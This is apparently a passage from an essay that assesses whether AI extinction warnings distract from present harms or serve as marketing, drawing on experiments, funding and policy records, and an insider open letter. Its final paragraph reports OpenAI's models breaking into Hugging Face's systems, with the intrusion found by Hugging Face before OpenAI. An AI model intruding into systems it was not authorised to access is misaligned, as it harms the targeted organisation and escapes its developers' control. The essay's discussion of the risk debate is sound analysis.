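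Gebru objects to where this talk directs blame as well as attention. She told Fortune (2023) that the idea of language models thinking for themselves "ascribes agency to a tool rather than the humans building the tool". If a bank's program unfairly refuses someone a loan, that person needs to know who built the program and who chose to use it. Talk of a mysterious and powerful machine makes it easier for the builders and the bank to avoid responsibility.

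Natasha Lennard made the argument again in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026), published six days after Jacob Coxon's resignation. She considers it a waste of time to speculate about what the executives believe, and argues that talk of extinction gives them a convenient way to avoid dealing with the known harms either way. She finds the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines just as the executives spoke up.

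The timing is weak evidence, though. Prominent warnings about extinction had been in the news since 2023, and this opposition grew anyway. We can't tell from the dates whether it would have grown faster without them.

Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) adds that exaggerating AI's abilities has encouraged people to use it in war and health care before it is good enough. If so, telling people that AI is powerful enough to end the world could do harm even if it distracted nobody.

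Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction argument from newspaper articles, blog posts and interviews:

1. Talk of AI risk has four effects:
   - Hype about AI and investment in it increase.
   - Technology executives dominate the debate about AI policy and argue for regulating themselves.
   - AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
   - Political leaders write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet.
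2. If talk of AI risk has these effects, it distracts from the harms that AI does now.
3. Therefore talk of AI risk distracts from those harms.

For each effect, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of AI risk causes it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. But Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the increase, and they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. More investment could also fund more work on present harms.

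They accept that AI executives are prominent in policy debates. But tobacco and energy executives were prominent too, and they usually played risks down. AI executives' power and money seem to explain their influence better than anything they say about extinction.

Swoboda and colleagues' evidence on companies and politicians is out of date. They found little sign that companies were steering discussion towards future risks. For example, when Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in early 2024, its chief executive called them unacceptable and took the feature offline. But by September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX were publicly urging a slowdown because of the danger to humanity. Swoboda and colleagues also pointed out that Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, had vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk in 2024 while signing several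 on deepfakes. Politicians clearly do spend time on catastrophic risk now. Three American states have since passed laws on the safety of the most advanced AI, and the lawmakers behind them urged the leading companies to work together to prevent a catastrophe, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

The second premise remains doubtful, because concern about one danger of AI can increase concern about others. Swoboda and colleagues concede, though, that some distraction is possible. A developer might have to choose between removing biased material from its training data, which would reduce present harms, and research that would do more to reduce the risk of extinction.

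The philosopher Huw Price, replying to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday, asked why we shouldn't care about both kinds of risk. He argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that regulators have to deal with both, so they should address them together. That may be good advice, but it isn't evidence that institutions follow it.

Calling AI risk a "distraction" also assumes an answer to the main question, which is how serious the risk is. Two people could agree on how many hours a parliament had spent on AI risk and still disagree about whether it had wasted them, because one puts the chance of extinction at 10% and the other at one in a million. Evidence about attention can show whether it shifted, but it can't settle that disagreement.

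### Three experiments with headlines

The best evidence on whether warnings distract the public comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). The two political scientists, based in Zurich, ran three experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans for Study 1, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for Study 2, and 4,800 Americans for Study 3, and nobody took part more than once.

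The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups read five headlines, each with a short introductory text. Each group's headlines covered one topic, either AI as a threat to humanity, present dangers such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. The fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone.

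Participants then rated AI's catastrophic risks, present harms and benefits. The main questions were how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened.

If extinction headlines distract people, those who read them should have rated present harms lower than people who read nothing. The table gives the average differences:

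| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause a catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
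| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-values need adjusting because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would look significant by chance, on average, even if the headlines had no effect.

The headlines made a catastrophe seem more possible, but worry about present harms did not consistently fall, and in Study 1 it rose slightly. People in every group also thought that AI was more capable of causing present harms than a catastrophe, and that present harms were more likely.

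The only result that supports the distraction argument is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which only just missed the usual threshold for significance. Hoes and Gilardi checked it in Study 3 and found a small rise instead. The p-value of that rise (0.45 before adjustment) implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely. But Study 3 had no British participants, so it can't rule out a larger effect in Britain.

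The experiments have three weaknesses that more participants wouldn't fix. The researchers had to ask about present harms to find out whether people had stopped thinking about them, and asking would have reminded anyone who had stopped. Participants could rate both dangers 9 out of 10, whereas somebody with one evening a week for campaigning has to choose between them. Participants also saw the headlines only once, and years of similar news might have a different effect.

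Emma Hoes describes the finding modestly in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that talk of distant dangers doesn't automatically make people less alert to present ones.

### Hearings, front pages and grants

Most defenders of the distraction argument worry more about institutions than about individual readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against a simple version of the argument but leaves open what happens to political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

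Hearing time and news coverage are scarcer than concern. A parliamentary committee that has ten days for hearings on AI and spends four of them on extinction has six left for everything else, however worried its members are about fraud. In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, the bioethicist Nancy Jecker suggests that editors are tempted to cover distant disasters because they want clicks. She adds that most people in the technology industry don't personally need to worry that a biased program will turn them down for a job or a loan.

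But total interest in AI can also grow. A government alarmed about extinction might double the number of hearings, and present harms would get more time than before. Only records of what institutions did can show whether present harms got more attention or less.

The most detailed attempt to check this is a late 2023 analysis that Swoboda and colleagues rely on. The analyst, who works on AI governance and is closer to the people worried about extinction, looked at what happened after AI risk became big news that spring.

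Google searches provide the most data. The analysis covers 14 topics connected with present harms, including algorithmic bias, copyright, and critics such as Gebru and Bender. Average interest in 11 of them was higher after the burst of news about extinction than in the months before. But interest in AI generally was also rising, so the analysis used a statistical model to separate its effect from that of interest in extinction. For ten topics, the effect of interest in extinction was indistinguishable from zero. It seemed to increase searches for Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and to reduce searches for copyright and AI ethics.

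A rise in searches for a topic doesn't refute the distraction argument, because they might have risen more without the interest in extinction. According to the model, this was true of copyright, even though searches for it rose more than those for any other topic. The model relies on strong assumptions, including that no outside event affected both kinds of search, so its estimates are weak evidence in either direction.

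Funding also continued. In 2021, the Ford Foundation awarded the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it awarded another $1.33 million over three. It also gave Gebru's research institute $1 million over three years in 2021, and later $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. However, foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may predate the news about extinction. The figures also can't show whether other donors funded research on extinction when they might otherwise have funded work on bias.

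Policy records from the same year are mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Members of Congress from both parties introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and interference in elections. But at the British government's summit on AI safety in November, three of the four roundtables on risk were about dangers related to extinction, and only one was about democracy, human rights and fairness. This is the clearest case of extinction crowding out other subjects. The organisers explained that they expected other international bodies and national governments to deal with present harms.

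Nobody seems to have repeated this analysis with newer data, but legislatures have continued to pass laws on present harms. In May 2025, the United States made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. That autumn, California enacted one of the state laws on catastrophic risk. Two weeks later, it enacted a law requiring operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. A legislature can evidently pass both kinds of law within weeks, but we don't know what else California would have passed if it had ignored catastrophic risk.

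September 2026 would be a better test than any of these examples, because Coxon's posts created a burst of attention that legislators and editors had not planned. A researcher could count hearings and news stories about deepfakes, data centres and biased algorithms in the weeks before and after them. If the distraction argument is right, the count should have fallen below its earlier trend after the posts.

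### Three claims in one slogan

"It's a sales pitch" usually combines the claims that the people giving the warning don't believe it, that it makes them money, and that the risk is therefore unreal. These three claims are easy to confuse because someone who believes one often believes them all. But a doctor can sincerely recommend an operation that she will be paid for and that the patient needs.

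The argument has many supporters. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* contains the line "The paranoia is the marketing." In May 2026, Bender told the BBC that AI companies' alarms were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

### Whether insiders believe it

In 2023, The Nation gave a common reason for doubting insiders' sincerity. It asked why, if AI is so dangerous, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had threatened to leave the European Union over regulation. The question is fair, but people often act against their own warnings. Altman may also have thought these particular rules would cost his company a lot without making anyone safer.

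Altman's earlier statements are hard to explain as marketing. In February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI and when he had no AI model to sell, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

The largest body of evidence about what insiders think is *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a public letter signed by people who work at the leading AI companies. The signatories wrote that AI might soon automate AI research, and they saw "a real risk" that its abilities would then grow faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow progress.

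akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list of signatories on 28 July, the day of publication. It had 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By 2 August, according to Willison (2026), the number had reached 1,324. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Coxon, who resigned six weeks later.

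If these people were lying, more than a thousand employees of rival companies would have to be keeping up the same pretence. Tyler Johnston, who runs a group that monitors AI companies, said such agreement was striking given the industry's "bitter rivalries" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The anonymous signatures may be the best evidence of sincerity, because those signers gained no personal publicity. On the first day, 267 people signed anonymously, almost a quarter of the total.

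But the letter did not commit any company to slowing down, and Nolan quotes a policy specialist who had talked to many of the signatories and reported that they didn't want a pause. Signing also didn't put most signatories in conflict with their employers, so it was less risky for them than resigning. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, and thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* notes that OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company.

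The letter also doesn't mention extinction. Some signatories went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Others wrote more generally about governance and giving society time to adapt. The Decoder points out that the signatories don't agree with one another.

People sign such letters for various reasons. *Why They're Worried* (2023), a set of interviews with experts who signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, found that not all of them shared its worries about extinction. One valued it as the first public statement by many technology leaders that AI is too important to leave to the free market. Another would have been happy if it did no more than draw public attention to AI's risks. Some who signed in 2026 may have had similar reasons.

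The list also doesn't show how common the worry is. Google has well over 100,000 employees, so 191 signatures are little evidence of what a typical employee there thinks. Almost half of the signatories worked at Anthropic, which attracts people already worried about AI.

Even so, the letter makes it very hard to argue that insiders in general don't believe their warnings. Hundreds of them seem to think that people could lose control of AI, though the letter doesn't show how likely they think this is or whether any particular executive is sincere. Gary Marcus, despite his scepticism, accepts Coxon's account of what his colleagues think.

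### Whether the warnings make money

Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, explains in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) why the warnings might attract investors. He reasons that AI companies need enormous investment, so they have to be selling an enormously powerful technology. "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails," he writes. He thinks the warnings help sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to, and he accepts that the risk may also be real.

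*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) lists other ways companies could benefit. Warnings might give them influence over regulation, since officials frightened of a technology turn to the people who understand it. Companies might appear to welcome regulation while avoiding rules for their ordinary products. Attention to distant dangers might also spare them awkward questions about copyright and surveillance.

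All of this is plausible, but Serazio offers little direct evidence that the warnings have made money. He mentions that investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI since the 2023 letter. But they also saw AI improve enormously over those years, which is a good reason to invest even for someone who has never heard a warning.

His own research on advertising suggests that companies don't expect fear to sell AI to the public. He studied more than 70 AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs. In the commercials he describes, AI organises a book club or helps a child write a fan letter. If the threat of extinction attracted customers, we might expect to see it in some advertisements.

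Public opinion is also hard to reconcile with a successful sales pitch. The Quinnipiac University Poll of September 2026 found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Only 3% had a lot. Just over half expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

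These figures don't settle the matter. People buy things from companies they distrust, as many bank customers do, and the poll can't show whether trust would be higher or lower without the warnings. It also leaves out investors, the most important audience for Serazio's argument. A fund manager who hears "this could kill us all" might think mainly of the profits.

AI shares fell during the September warnings, as Lennard acknowledges. But share prices fall for many reasons, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publicly traded at the time. A better test would compare what investors offered for AI companies shortly before and after each major warning, controlling for new products and overall market movements.

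Some warnings have clearly hurt AI companies' business. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for years. According to Axios, the disclosure pushed the Trump administration into acting as the industry's gatekeeper. Anthropic later had to suspend two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own models after officials judged it similarly capable. A company that wanted only to impress investors would have reason to avoid that kind of attention.

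Regulation can still favour the companies that ask for it. A large company can afford safety tests that would bankrupt a small one, and a company in the lead might welcome a pause that kept its competitors behind. Warnings may therefore protect a company's position in the long term, even if they reduce its sales in the short term. Nobody has published an estimate of the net effect.

Technology companies don't all make this pitch, either. For years, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind warned that AI could cause human extinction, while those of Nvidia, Amazon and most other technology giants played down the risk, although they all had AI products or chips to sell. Perhaps a young company that needs investors gains more from sounding revolutionary than an established one does.

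### Why a motive doesn't make the risk unreal

Even if every insider who warns about AI were lying and every warning made money, the risk could still be real. Burglar alarm sellers profit from the fear of burglary, and some exaggerate the danger, but burglaries still happen. To find out how common burglary is, we would check crime records rather than the sellers' motives.

A commercial motive makes a warning weaker evidence. Suppose someone puts the risk at 5% before hearing any warnings. If they think companies are twice as likely to warn when the risk is real as when it isn't, a warning should raise their estimate to about 9.5%. If they think companies would warn just as often either way, because it pays, their estimate should stay at 5%. They would have reason to go below 5% only if they thought companies were more likely to warn when there was no danger. So even a complete case that the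 warnings are advertising would usually return people to their original estimate without giving them a reason to feel safe.

The same reasoning works against insiders who expect people to believe them because they are sincere. Sincere people are often wrong, and those who chose to work on AI may overestimate its power for the same reasons that attracted them to it.

A sales motive can't explain warnings from people with nothing to sell, such as Geoffrey Hinton, who gave up a job at Google to speak more freely. Defenders of the sales-pitch argument can reply that such people help the companies by accident. *Views on AI aren't binary* includes the claim that well-meaning academics and campaigners can promote corporate interests without intending to. That may be true, but the fact that companies benefit from a warning is no reason to think it is false.

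Some of the evidence doesn't depend on trusting AI companies. Nolan writes that when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and reported it to the police days before OpenAI worked out that its own models were responsible. OpenAI can't have invented the break-in to impress investors, though it doesn't show that AI will cause human extinction.
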